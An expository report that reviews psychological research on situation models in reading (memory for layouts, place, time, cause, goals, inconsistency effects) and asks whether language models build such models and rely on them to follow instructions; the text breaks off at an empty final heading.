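# Do language models build situation models, and does reliable instruction following depend on them?

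## What a situation model is, and what would count as having one

A situation model is a mental representation of the state of affairs that a text describes, including the people and things in it, the time and place, and the causes and goals involved. The idea comes from the psychology of reading. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes how the field's view of comprehension changed. Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought that readers understood a text by building a mental representation of the text itself. The field then came to see language as a set of instructions for building a representation of what the text is about. Researchers who study language models have since borrowed the term, because a language model that produces fluent text may not keep track of what the text describes.

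### Wording, textbase and situation

In a short story, Nadia puts the cellar key in the blue tin and leaves for work. At noon Omar moves the key to the desk drawer and fills the tin with biscuits. An hour later Nadia messages him: "Please give the neighbour the key from the tin."

A reader can represent this text at three levels. The wording is the exact string of words, "fills the tin with biscuits" rather than "puts biscuits in the tin". The textbase is a network of the text's propositions, or small units of meaning, without the reader's inferences about the situation. In the notation of Frank (2004), *Computational modeling of discourse comprehension*, the story yields PUT(NADIA,KEY,IN TIN), MOVE(OMAR,KEY,TO DRAWER) and FILL(OMAR,TIN,WITH BISCUITS), and two propositions connect when they share an argument such as KEY. The situation model represents the circumstances themselves, most of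 which the text doesn't state. The key is in the drawer, and the tin holds no key. Nadia probably still believes the key is in the tin, and she wants the neighbour to be able to get into the cellar.

Someone with only the textbase could repeat the story accurately and then hand the neighbour a tin of biscuits. Kintsch and Rawson's *Comprehension* makes the same point with a passage about heart valves. A reader who doesn't connect the passage to the layout of the heart's chambers may recite it and say that it is about valves, but cannot draw correct inferences about how the heart works.

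The term "situation model" comes from a 1983 book by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. A situation model, in their words as quoted by Gernsbacher, represents "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation, a text is about". In the same year, Johnson-Laird's *Mental models* described comprehension as trying to build and update a model of the described situation. Many authors now use "situation model" and "mental model" interchangeably, although Kaup, Kelter and Habel (1999), in *Taking the Functional Aspect of Mental Models as a Starting Point*, point out that the terms have different theoretical roots. Johnson-Laird's 1983 theory also makes the strong claim that a model built from text is of the same type as one built from seeing the events. This report uses "situation model" without that claim, which would be hard even to state for a program that has only ever processed text.

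Memory experiments can distinguish the levels. In one from 1972, which Zwaan and Radvansky describe, people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath *them*. Many later believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*. People rarely made that mistake when the turtles had rested *beside* the log. The pronoun and the propositions change in the same way in both cases, but the layout differs. A fish beneath a log is also beneath the turtles on top of it, but not beneath turtles beside it.

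Frank reports a finer test by Fletcher and Chrysler. People read stories that ranked five objects, such as art treasures by price, and then chose which of two words had ended one of the sentences. Some choices were between synonyms (carpet or rug), so only memory for the wording could help. In others, the two words gave different propositions that were both true in the story (carpet or painting). In the rest, the wrong word made the sentence false in the story, so it described a different situation (carpet or vase). People beat chance on the synonyms, did better when the propositions differed, and did best when the situations differed.

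These results do not show that the mind stores the three levels separately, and Kintsch and Rawson explicitly decline to claim that it does. The textbase is the least certain of the levels. Frank mentions three experts who divided one simple sentence into three, five and seven propositions, and notes that some evidence for propositions could equally reflect a mental image of the scene. We should therefore not require a language model to separate the levels cleanly, since nobody has established that people do.

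### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the list at every position in the text. The numbers computed in this process are called activations. The network uses those from the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

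Positions exchange information through attention. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the sentence "John hit the ball with the bat". The network computes a query, another list of numbers, from "bat" and compares it with the list for each word in the context. Each comparison gives a similarity score s_j. The formula w_j = exp(g·s_j) / Σ_k exp(g·s_k), where g is a scale factor, converts the scores into positive weightings that add up to one. The network then sums the context words' lists, each multiplied by its weighting. "Hit" gets a large weighting, so the result favours the baseball bat over the animal.

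This mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct account of where the key is. After "The key is now in the", attention can draw on "tin" as easily as on "drawer", so the model has to learn in training to favor the right word. According to Graesser and Zwaan, human readers mostly retain the exact wording of only the latest clause, whereas a language model can attend to every earlier token within its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. The model is like a reader who still has the page open, so tests based on the memory errors that revealed situation models in people will not transfer directly.

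*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) summarises the stages of training. In pretraining, the network predicts a token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually occurred and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This produces a base model, which continues text. Given Nadia's message, it might well write her next one. Instruction tuning then trains the base model to respond to requests, often with the help of human ratings of its answers.

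### Two questions

Whether a language model builds situation models is a separate question from whether reliable instruction following depends on them, though the two are easily confused. Following an instruction here means doing what the request asks, including its conditions and limits, in the actual situation.

A language model could build situation models without using them to follow instructions. Suppose its activations correctly encode that the key is in the drawer. It might still reply to Nadia that the neighbour has the key from the tin, because replies to requests tend to echo the request. When it does comply correctly, it might be using learned patterns of phrasing and not the encoded location. Many instructions, such as a request to answer in French, hardly involve a described situation.

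It could also be that no person or machine can reliably carry out requests like Nadia's in an unfamiliar household without representing where things are, and that a given language model doesn't represent this. That model would do well on requests that resemble its training data and fail on others, and its fluency would make the failures hard to notice. Claiming that a particular model follows instructions by using a situation model therefore requires evidence that it builds one and that this representation influences its responses.

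### Five criteria

Evidence that a language model has a situation model can be weaker or stronger. Five criteria mark the grades.

1. Correct answers about the situation. The model names the right place when someone asks where the key is. With a base model, which does not reliably answer questions, researchers can compare probabilities instead: *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) takes a higher probability for an object's final location than for its starting one as the mark of an accurate situation model. Only non-trivial cases count, meaning those that a model cannot get right by repeating the initial description or guessing the commonest answer. Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish a situation model, which concerns one particular occasion, from a schema, which represents the stereotype. By that standard the key story is a poor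 test, since keys often do lie in drawers. Omar should have used the bread bin.

2. The state readable from activations. The state is the set of facts that hold at a given point, here that the key is in the drawer. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from the activations, recovers it.

3. The state used in producing the output. Information can sit in a network without doing anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two conditions from the philosopher Harding that keep these matters apart: the activations must bear information about a property, and the system must use that information for its task. The usual test is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, after which the answer should change as predicted. A harder demand is that the model's mistakes should trace back to mistakes in the represented state. *Implicit Representations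 of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) concedes that its own interventions leave this open.

4. Incremental updating. The represented state changes as each new sentence arrives. The alternative is query-time computation, in which the network works out the relevant part of the state only when a question makes it necessary.

5. Generality across wording and content. The same representation does its work when Omar "shifts" the key, when the story concerns files in folders, and when the setting is unlike anything in training. Mahowald and colleagues warn that success confined to one surface form may indicate a mechanism unlike the human one.

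The criteria are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but incremental updating doesn't quite fit that order. A network that computed the state of the situation only on demand, but used it and did so across all kinds of text, would still have something that deserves to be called a situation model. The theory of human readers doesn't require constant updating either. Kaup and colleagues argue that it allows people to revise a part of the model only when they need that part. If a language model failed to update incrementally, we would therefore describe what it has differently, but the failure wouldn't show that it has no situation model.

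Studies also define "situation model" differently. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) defines it as the web of entities and relations that a text implies without specifying. Zwaan and Radvansky define it as a combination of explicit statements and inferences. A language model might therefore track every stated move of the key but miss that Nadia is mistaken, or recognize her mistake but miss some of the moves.

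### Whether predicting text could be enough

One well-known argument, if correct, would settle much of this in advance. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn this relation, because it receives the expressions but never the intents. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult or asks how to fend off a bear with sticks, it cannot reply usefully, because it has never connected words like "rope" or "coconut" with anything in the world.

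The argument concerns a kind of understanding that goes beyond what a situation model requires. An octopus that had never seen a tin could in principle still represent which named thing is in which named container, and update this when a message reports a move. Bender and Koller also exempt systems trained on data that specify relations between texts, such as reading-comprehension sets, and allow that programs published together with their tests offer partial grounding. Instruction tuning plausibly falls outside the strict argument too, because it often uses people's judgements of whether a reply did what they asked. The argument still gives reason to be cautious about fluent replies, since a willing reader supplies much of their meaning.

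For McClelland and colleagues, the target of understanding is the situation: entities, their properties and relations, and how these change. For example, when John spreads jam on bread with a knife that someone had dipped in poison, readers fear for him although no sentence mentions poisoned bread. McClelland and colleagues argued that the models of the time fell short because they trained only on language tasks and kept no memory of situations beyond a fixed span of text, the context window. They sketched a system that adds vision, action and a fast-learning memory. They cite an agent in a virtual room that learned to lift 20 objects but to put only ten of them in a particular place. When told to put the other ten there, it did so with over 90% accuracy, while versions with a poorer view of the room generalised significantly worse. This supports the view that rich experience helps small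 agents, but it does not show that text is insufficient for large models. Developers have also lengthened the context window a great deal since then.

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to do things in the world. They class situation modelling as functional because the brain's language network does not appear to track structure above the clause, whereas a different network follows stories in both words and pictures. They found that language models' grammar was close to human level but that their ability to track situations was in dispute, with errors such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They argue that next-word prediction need not produce functional competence, though they do not claim that a system trained on text cannot acquire it. Their assessment covers models only up to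 GPT-4, so it is more dated than the distinction itself. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the division found in the brain also exists inside language models.

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, turn the same neuroscience into a theory of understanding. They propose that the brain's language system builds only a shallow approximation of meaning, and that deep understanding requires it to export information to regions that model minds, objects and places. They regard early language models such as GPT-2 as the clearest examples of shallow understanding, but cite evidence that larger models trained on text alone can develop comparable specialisations. Their theory therefore leaves open whether a text-trained network can understand deeply, and suggests looking for a division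 of labour inside it. The evidence for the theory in people is clear only for reasoning about other minds and mostly suggestive elsewhere. Casto and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed way to measure from behaviour how deeply even a person has understood a text, which is a good reason not to judge whether language models understand from correct answers alone.

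## What readers keep track of: entities, place, time, cause and goals

Psychologists have no agreed measure of understanding, so they have mostly compared how people respond to two versions of a text that differ by a word or two but describe different situations. They measure how fast people read the next sentence, how fast they recognise a test word, or what they remember afterwards. If readers held only the text in mind, both versions should produce nearly the same results.

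### Memory for the situation

In Bransford, Barclay and Franks's 1972 turtle experiment, people's mistakes suggested that they had stored the described layout. Ten years later, Mani and Johnson-Laird found that people do this mainly when the text allows only one layout. In the materials, as Zwaan and Radvansky describe them, A, B and C stand in a row from left to right, with D in front of A. Three sentences fix the arrangement: A is behind D, A is to the left of B, and C is to the right of B. If the last sentence is instead "C is to the right of A", B and C could be in either order. In a later recognition test, people who had read the unambiguous description were more likely to accept statements that it implied but did not contain. People who had read the ambiguous one remembered the exact wording better, apparently because they had no single situation to build and relied on the sentences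 instead.

Fletcher and Chrysler's 1990 word-choice experiment shows more precisely what the situation adds. *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2007) reproduces its story about art treasures. George's cheapest treasure is a Persian rug. He also owns a French painting that cost $12,000 and an Indian necklace that cost $13,500, and his most expensive pieces are a Ming vase and a Greek statue. His wife is angry to find out that the necklace cost more than the carpet. After reading ten such stories, people had to choose whether that sentence had ended with "carpet" or with one alternative, which was "rug", "painting" or "vase". They did best when the alternative was "vase".

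The improvement from "painting" to "vase" is the important one for situation models. Both words name objects in the story, and either one makes the sentence something George's wife never heard. Only the order of prices distinguishes them, and the story never directly compares the necklace with the vase.

Knowledge of a subject can matter more to this kind of memory than skill with language. When Schneider and Körkel gave children a text about a soccer match, third-graders who knew the game well recalled 54% of the text's ideas, compared with 42% for seventh-graders who did not. Zwaan and Radvansky propose that the younger children could build the situation from what they already knew, while the older ones had to build it from scratch.

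### Entities and place

A reader first has to work out which expressions refer to the same person. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a news item that refers to one man as "Lamar Alexander", "the former Tennessee governor", "he" and "a moderate candidate with new ideas". In their account, the reader creates one mental token for the man and attaches each new description to it.

Zwaan and three colleagues measured this kind of linking in Americans translating from French. French has no neuter pronoun, so *elle* can refer to a Catholic tradition mentioned one sentence earlier, and a translator must make that connection to write "it" instead of "she". Graduate students of French wrote "it" in 90% of cases, while third-semester undergraduates wrote "he" or "she" in 63%. The comparison is loose because the graduate students also knew much more French.

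Readers also keep objects near the main character more readily available in memory than distant ones. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem tested this in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension* (1987), using pairs of texts with matching propositions. In one version John put on his sweatshirt before going jogging, and in the other he took it off. The story continued about John without mentioning the sweatshirt again, and two sentences later people had to say whether the word "sweatshirt" had occurred in the text. They took longer if John had taken the sweatshirt off, although the word was equally far back in both versions. In another experiment, people also took longer to read a sentence that referred back to the sweatshirt if he had taken it off.

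Readers can use a character's location to work out what a phrase refers to. In an example from *Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Bower and Morrow, 1990), John walks past a car and into a house, and the next sentence is "The windows were dirty." Readers take these to be the windows of the house, even if the first sentence mentions the car last, as in "John walked into the house after passing the car." If John is still walking past the car on his way to the house, they take the windows to be the car's.

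Morrow, Greenspan and Bower published the best-known study of place in 1987. Forty Stanford undergraduates memorised the plans of a warehouse and a research centre, each with four rooms and four objects in every room, until they could reproduce both without error. They then read eight 19-line stories about characters who moved around one of the buildings, for example to look for a burglar or tidy up before an inspection. Four times in each story, the names of two objects appeared after a sentence such as "Wilbur walked from the library into the reception room", and the reader pressed a key to say whether both objects were in the same room.

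Readers answered fastest about objects in the room Wilbur had just entered, slower about objects in the room he had left, slower still about those in another room of the same building, and slowest about those in the other building. The room he had entered kept its advantage even when the sentence named it first and the room he had left second, so readers were not simply quicker with whichever room the text had named last.

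In a follow-up, sentences described characters walking from one room to another without mentioning the room in between. Readers answered questions about this middle room faster than questions about the starting room, even though the starting room had been mentioned. They had evidently traced the route on their mental plan of the rooms.

All these people had memorized a floor plan and expected questions about it. *Mental Models and Narrative Comprehension* (1993) reports that readers built such detailed models only when some of the test pairs named the protagonist, as in "Wilbur, lamp", which gave them a reason to keep track of where he was. So the experiments establish that people can follow a character from room to room, but researchers dispute how far they do so unprompted.

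*Discourse-mediation of the mapping between language and the visual world* (Altmann and Kamide, 2009) describes an experiment closer to ordinary comprehension and to the tracking that the story of the cellar key requires. Thirty-two students looked at a picture of a woman, an empty table, and a bottle and a wine glass on the floor. Some heard that the woman would put the glass onto the table, and others heard that she was too lazy to do so. Both groups then heard that she would pick up the bottle and pour the wine carefully into the glass. The picture didn't change, so it still showed the glass on the floor.

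The researchers recorded where listeners looked between "pour" and the final words "the glass", while they were anticipating where the wine would go. Listeners looked at the empty table on 29% of trials if they had heard that the woman would move the glass there, and on 13% if they had heard she was too lazy to move it. They still looked more at the visible glass in both conditions, at 44% and 48% respectively. Describing the move therefore shifted part of their attention to an empty spot. In a second experiment, the picture disappeared before the speech began, and people still looked toward the described location on the blank screen.

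People also use situations to organise long-term memory. Radvansky and colleagues had people learn short sentences about where objects were. For example, a potted palm was in the hotel and in the museum, and a pay phone was also in the museum. The more places an object was in, the longer people took to recognise each fact about it. They were not slowed in this way when several objects were in one place, presumably because one museum can contain them all and people stored them together.

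Radvansky and colleagues then used places that hold only one person, such as a phone booth or a witness stand, and the pattern reversed. Several people in one phone booth caused a delay, but one banker in several places did not. The sentences have the same form in both experiments, so their form cannot explain the reversal. The experiments differ in which facts could plausibly belong to a single situation.

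### Time

Unless a text signals otherwise, readers assume that events happened in the order they are told. When a text tells events out of order, people answer fewer comprehension questions correctly. Zwaan proposed that readers also assume each event immediately follows the previous one, so a phrase like "an hour later" makes them start a new stretch of time.

An earlier experiment by Anderson, Garrod and Sanford suggested something similar. In a story set in a cinema, readers had more trouble with a reference to the projectionist after the story skipped six hours than after it skipped ten minutes. But six hours later the main character has probably left the cinema, so a change of place could explain the result.

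Zwaan's 1996 experiments avoided this. In one story, Maurice is holding the grand opening of his art gallery, and the next event follows "a moment later", "an hour later" or "a day later". A reception can easily still be going on after an hour, as a separate group of readers had confirmed, but not after a day. The effects of "an hour" and "a day" did not reliably differ, but both differed from the effect of "a moment". If readers moved on only when the occasion was over, an hour should have had the same effect as a moment. If they responded to the length of the gap, a day should have had a larger effect than an hour.

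Zwaan (2013), in *Maurice is Back! Time in Narrative Comprehension*, reports that people took longer to read sentences that jumped an hour in time than sentences that jumped a moment. After the hour's jump, they were also slower to recognise a word for something that had happened before it, such as "beaming". After they had finished all the stories, one event reminded them of another less readily when the two were an hour apart than when they were a moment apart.

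A later study confirmed only part of this. Weingartner and Myers adapted the same stories and tracked readers' eyes. Time jumps again slowed reading, but readers recognised words from before a jump of an hour as fast as words from before a jump of a moment. According to Zwaan, Weingartner and Myers point to a difference in the test words, which named actions in the 1996 study and lasting things in theirs. A jump in time might therefore make earlier actions less accessible in readers' memory without affecting lasting things.

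That can't be the full explanation, because Rinck and Bower (2000), in *Temporal and spatial distance in situation models*, found the effect with furniture. Their readers memorised the layout of a research centre, then followed Calvin, a janitor, as he passed through the lounge to another room, which he cleaned for either ten minutes or two hours. They were then asked whether the bed was in the lounge. When the text spent two sentences on the cleaning, answers took an average of 2.53 seconds after ten minutes of cleaning and 2.69 seconds after two hours. With five sentences, they took 2.63 and 2.77 seconds. The difference between two sentences and five was not reliable, and in a second experiment one sentence and six gave practically identical times. Over this range, answer times depended on how much time had passed in the story rather than how much text had.

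Kelter, Kaup and Claus (2004) summarise the evidence as showing that, after a jump in time, things from the earlier situation become less accessible unless they are also part of the new one. This could fit both results. Calvin has nothing more to do with the bed in the lounge, whereas the lasting things in the Maurice stories may still have been present an hour later.

Rinck and Bower also did not find that readers slowed down at a longer time jump. Their readers spent 2.47 seconds on the sentence with the hours and 2.46 seconds on the one with the minutes. The results may differ from Zwaan's because the time phrase closed an episode in their sentence but opened one in his stories. Readers often slow down at a time jump, but not always.

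Readers also distinguish events that are still going on from events that are over. People take longer to recognise the word "playing" after reading that a man stopped playing the piano than after reading that he was still playing, although they have just read the word in both cases. A change of verb form can be enough to signal the difference. In four experiments published in 2000, Magliano and Schleich compared activities described as in progress ("was baking") with activities described as completed ("baked"). Readers more often judged an activity to be still going on later in the story if it had been described as in progress, and it faded from their memory more slowly. Their judgements also depended on what they knew about how long such activities usually take.

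### Cause

Texts leave out most causal links. Keenan, Baillet and Brown (1984) and Myers, Shinjo and Duffy (1987) studied how readers supply them, using pairs of sentences whose events were more or less closely related. In an invented example, "Next morning Ana's ankle was swollen" might follow "Ana fell down the stairs", "Ana carried a sofa down the stairs" or "Ana bought a newspaper". People read the pairs one sentence at a time and later tried to recall the second sentence when shown the first.

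The weaker the causal relation, the longer people took to read the second sentence. But recall was best for pairs with a moderate relation, like the sofa and the ankle. Myers and colleagues argued that such pairs both allow and require the reader to work out a connection. A fall explains a swollen ankle without further thought, and a newspaper doesn't explain it at all.

Duffy, Shinjo and Myers tested this in 1990 by asking people to write a sentence linking each pair. When people did this, the moderately related pairs lost their advantage in recall. This is good evidence that the advantage came from a link the readers had added, since the text did not contain one.

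Singer and colleagues showed that readers draw on general knowledge to make such a link. Some participants read that Mark poured a bucket of water on a bonfire, and others read that he placed the bucket beside it. Both groups then read that the bonfire went out. Those who had read that he poured the water were quicker to answer "Does water extinguish fire?" Both versions mention water and fire, so those words alone can't have caused the difference.

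Over a whole story these links form a network. Trabasso and van den Broek (1985) took each statement in a story and asked which earlier events had caused it or made it possible. Bower and Morrow illustrate the idea with rustlers who steal cattle. The theft causes the sheriff to chase them, the chase leads them to shoot at him, and he eventually captures them and recovers the herd. A description of the sheriff's hat would have no links. The number of links a statement has predicts how important readers think it is, how likely they are to recall it, and whether they include it in a summary. Links can also join sentences that are far apart, so a statement's importance doesn't depend on the sentences next to it.

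Cause also affects which locations readers remember. In one version of a story by Zwaan and colleagues, Christine is in danger of stepping on a pushpin. People recognised the word "pushpin" faster in that version than in one without the danger, even before anything had happened to her. Readers who thought aloud predicted that she would step on it.

### Goals

Characters' goals are the most common causes in stories, and readers keep them available until the character has achieved them. Suh and Trabasso (1993) found that information about a goal is more available to readers if the character has failed to achieve it than if she has succeeded. This helps readers because an unachieved goal may explain what the character does next. For example, if Betty wants to buy her mother a present but comes home without one and starts to knit a sweater, the reader can guess whom it is for. Later work by Radvansky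 and colleagues found that even achieved goals stay more available than neutral details.

Readers often infer a character's goal because the text doesn't state it. They gather from "Roger went to the grocery store" that he wanted to buy groceries, but not that he drove there. Such inferences take time. According to Bower and Morrow, people see at once why a hungry man eats a pizza, but need an extra step to work out why he opens the yellow pages. Readers also slow down as a character acquires more unrelated goals, as if they had to search a longer list for the one that explains each action.

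The effects of place may be partly effects of goals. In one of Morrow and Bower's experiments, a character stood in one room and thought about doing something in another, such as painting its walls. Readers took 2.18 seconds to answer questions about objects in the room he was thinking about, 2.36 seconds for the room he was standing in, and 2.35 seconds for an unrelated room. Bower and Morrow concluded that readers attend to the place where something relevant to the character's plans is likely to happen, which is usually where the character is.

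### The event-indexing model

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser combined these findings in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995). In their event-indexing model, readers build a situation model out of events, indexing each new event by time, place, protagonist, cause and goal.

1. Assign the event its five indices.
2. Compare each one with the relevant part of the situation model built so far. For time this is the most recent event, but for goals it can be any goal still unachieved, however long ago the text mentioned it.
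3. Where an index matches, link the new event to the old one. Where it doesn't, update the situation model, for instance by starting a new stretch of time.
4. Pay for each break. The fewer indices the event shares with the existing situation model, the harder it is to integrate.

In the original version, all five indices count equally, so the predicted difficulty of an event depends only on the number of breaks, from zero to five.

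In the story of the cellar key, for example, three events happen after Nadia puts the key in the blue tin and leaves for work.

| Index | At noon Omar moves the key to the drawer | He fills the tin with biscuits | An hour later Nadia messages him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Break: it is now noon | Match | Break: an hour has passed |
| Place | Break: back to the house | Match | Break: Nadia is at work |
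| Protagonist | Break: Omar is new | Match | Match: both are known |
| Cause | Match: Nadia left the key where he found it | Match: the tin is now free | Break: nothing Omar did prompts the message |
| Goal | Break: Omar wants the tin | Match | Break: Nadia wants the neighbour to have the key |
| Breaks | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The event-indexing model predicts that readers will read about the biscuits with little effort and slow down for the events on either side. It also predicts that they will link Omar's two actions in memory. Zwaan, Langston and Graesser tested the memory prediction by having people read stories and then group the verbs that belonged together. The groupings strongly supported the model.

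Some entries in the table are debatable. Nadia's message arguably has a cause in the story, since she names the tin because she put the key there. Researchers who apply the model have to make many such judgements. The breaks they count also often coincide, because a jump in time tends to bring a change of place. Zwaan and Radvansky later called the equal weighting relatively simplistic. They regard causes and goals as the core of a narrative and time as crucial, but in 1998 they thought the importance of space was still unsettled.

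The gap is bigger for the cellar key. The procedure specifies when readers must update their situation model and roughly how much effort that will take, but not what the model should contain afterwards. No row of the table records that the key is in the drawer, or that Nadia is mistaken about it. Zwaan and Radvansky knew of no research at the time on how readers update the changing characteristics of people and objects. Altmann and Kamide's wine glass experiment partly fills this gap, but the classic experiments still offer a much more detailed standard for shifts of time, cause and goal than for keeping track of where objects are.

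### The inconsistency effect

If readers have a situation model, they should have trouble with a sentence that conflicts with it, even if the sentence makes sense on its own. Albrecht and O'Brien tested this in 1993 with a story in which Mary is either a vegetarian or a fan of junk food. Participants then read some unrelated sentences, followed by "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries." They took longer to read this sentence if Mary was a vegetarian. It causes trouble only for a reader who still remembers that she is a vegetarian and connects that with her order.

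Albrecht and O'Brien timed whole sentences, so they couldn't tell when in a sentence readers noticed the conflict. Guzman and Klin (2000) timed single lines and found a reliable delay only on the line after the inconsistency, which suggested that readers check a sentence against the story only as they finish it. In *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies* (Stewart, Kidd and Haigh, 2009), thirty people read 16 passages one word at a time, pressing a button for each new word. In one passage Carly, a singer, starts a song standing either at the side or at the centre of the stage. Four sentences later she moves "to the centre of the stage". People took 643 milliseconds to read this phrase if she had been at the side and 712 if she was already at the centre. Reading times for the rest of the sentence did not differ reliably, so readers had noticed the problem as they reached it.

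Their second experiment used situations that were merely unlikely. Ben quickly picks up an injured boy from the road, having just turned 25 in one version of the story and 81 in the other, where he walks with a cane. People took 1,379 milliseconds to read the words describing the rescue when Ben was young and 1,539 when he was old. Again, there was no reliable difference afterwards.

Some of these results might not require much of a situation model. In an influential account by Myers and O'Brien, each word automatically activates related material in memory, and reading slows if the two clash. "Cheeseburger" might clash with "vegetarian" in this way no matter who was ordering. Carly's case is harder to explain by association between words. Readers of the inconsistent version had already seen the phrase "centre of the stage", which ought to have made it easier to read the second time. They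 found it harder, because a person who is already at the centre can't move there.

### Signatures to look for in a machine

The most useful results for judging a language model are those where the wording and the situation lead to different predictions. Researchers can't measure a model's reading times, but they can check whether a conflict or break in the described situation lowers the probability the model assigns to the next word. Results that depend on forgetting need more adaptation, because the model can still access the earlier text.

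| Signature | Human result | What the wording alone would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing sentences that fit the same situation | People mistake "beneath it" for "beneath them" only if the turtles are on the log | Equal confusion whether the turtles are on the log or beside it |
| Rejecting false sentences more reliably than true ones that never occurred | "Vase" is easier to reject than "painting" | Equal difficulty |
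| Access by distance in the story | Objects near the character come to mind faster | Speed depends on how recently the text mentioned the object |
| Anticipating from the updated location | More looks go to the table once the glass is to be there | No more looks to the table than if the woman leaves the glass where it is |
| Losing access to what is over | "Playing" is slower to recognise after "stopped playing" | No difference, since the word is equally recent |
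| A break at a time jump | "An hour later" usually slows reading and weakens the link between events | No difference from "a moment later" |
| Supplying missing causes | Pouring water on the fire, but not placing it nearby, brings to mind that water puts out fire | No difference, since both versions mention water and fire |
| Importance by causal links | Well-connected events dominate recall and summaries | Importance depends on position or repetition |
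| Keeping unachieved goals active | Failed goals stay more available than achieved ones | No difference if the text mentions both equally |
| Slowing at a distant inconsistency | Moving to the centre is harder to read if Carly is already there | Easier reading, since the phrase has occurred before |

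## How much of the situation people represent, and whether they need it to follow instructions

A language model that misses something that follows from a text may be doing no worse than an ordinary reader. Experiments show that people can represent a situation in detail, but some gave readers a reason to do so, for example by asking which room Wilbur was in. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about how much readers infer when nothing prompts them.

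### What readers infer without being asked

In *Inference during reading*, McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) proposed the minimalist hypothesis. It holds that readers automatically make an inference only if it rests on easily available information, from the text or from general knowledge, or if they need it for local coherence, which means making sense of nearby statements together. Any further inferences depend on the reader's goals and build on this minimal understanding. In the story of the cellar key, Nadia's message about the tin comes right after a sentence about the tin. Nothing seems to be missing, so a reader might never work out that she is mistaken.

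The constructionist theory, which Graesser, Singer and Trabasso set out in 1994, predicts that readers look for explanations of why things happen across the whole story, even where neighbouring sentences already fit together. They should infer causes and characters' goals, but not details that explain nothing, such as how Roger travelled to the grocery store. On this theory, a reader would wonder why Nadia mentions the tin and realise that nobody has told her about the move. The same three researchers criticised the minimalist hypothesis directly that year in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*.

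Many well-known results fit both theories. Readers of the bonfire story, for instance, need the fact that water extinguishes fire to connect two adjacent sentences, so both theories predict that they will think of it. McKoon and Ratcliff found in the 1980s that people who read about an actress falling from a fourteenth storey do not firmly infer that she dies. This fits the constructionist theory too, because constructionists don't expect readers to predict consequences.

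A better test uses a sentence that makes sense alongside its neighbours but is explained or contradicted by something much earlier in the text. For example, readers slow down when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. They also keep a character's unachieved goals available in memory. These results favour the constructionists, unless a minimalist replies that the earlier information was "easily available" all along. *Minimalism versus constructionism* criticises minimalism for leaving room for this reply, and calls it a hedged and less testable version of an older theory. The paper also argues that the two views are not true opposites, because readers often need a model of the situation just to connect two neighbouring sentences.

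But the minimalists are right that much of the evidence for rich inferences comes from tasks that encourage special effort, as the questions about Wilbur did. What readers know also limits what they can infer, whichever theory is right. A reader who doesn't know what a foot valve does can accept "The pump ran dry because the foot valve had stuck open" without seeing how the two events are connected.

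### Bringing earlier text back when it matters

Readers might also notice conflicts between distant parts of a text without keeping the whole situation in mind, if each word automatically reactivates related material, as Myers and O'Brien proposed in 1998. In one of the stories behind this memory-based view, a ship's captain sits down at his desk to finish an inventory but is called away, and the story moves on to other things. When he returns and sits down at his desk, the word "desk" should remind the reader of the unfinished inventory. Albrecht and Myers found experimental support for this.

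Myers and O'Brien turned the idea into a computer simulation called the Resonance model. *World Knowledge in Computational Models of Discourse Comprehension* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2008) describes the simulation and reports a rerun of it. The simulation represents a text as a network, with a node for each concept, proposition and sentence. Links depend on which items share a sentence or an argument. When a new sentence arrives, its nodes send signals along their links. Each node that receives a signal gains "resonance" equal to the signal's strength and sends signals on. The signals fade at a rate β. Once they have died away, the four nodes with the most resonance stay in working memory for the next sentence.

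Frank and colleagues tried values of β from 0.005 to 0.7 on the captain's story, and the inventory came back only between 0.019 and 0.048. When they linked all the concepts in the story that are related in meaning, as a reader's general knowledge would, the inventory didn't come back at any value of β. Concepts with many links tend to take up the four places. This result counts against one simulation, whose designers had left out world knowledge for simplicity, but not against the finding about readers. It suggests that association alone brings back too much, and that something else has to pick out what matters.

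Attention gives a language model a similar shortcut. The model could react to Mary's cheeseburger as people do, by drawing on the word "vegetarian", without keeping a running record of Mary.

### Good-enough comprehension

Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro argued in 2002 that readers often settle for an interpretation that is good enough for the task at hand. Minimalism concerns what readers add to a text, but this account also predicts that they will sometimes misunderstand the text itself. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", many people say that Anna dressed the baby. Grammatically, the sentence can only mean that Anna dressed herself while the baby played. People also tend to answer when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah.

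A good-enough reader of the key story could easily believe that the neighbour should get the key from the tin, because the key is in the tin in both the first and last sentences.

The theory cannot fully explain how people read, because readers noticed the problem with Carly's move across the stage within a few words. But it is hard to reject, because it allows for careful reading whenever the task requires it. Overall, the evidence fits the view that readers routinely connect neighbouring sentences, often recover earlier material when something in the text points back to it, and build a detailed layout mainly when they have a use for one.

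### Small changes and fresh starts

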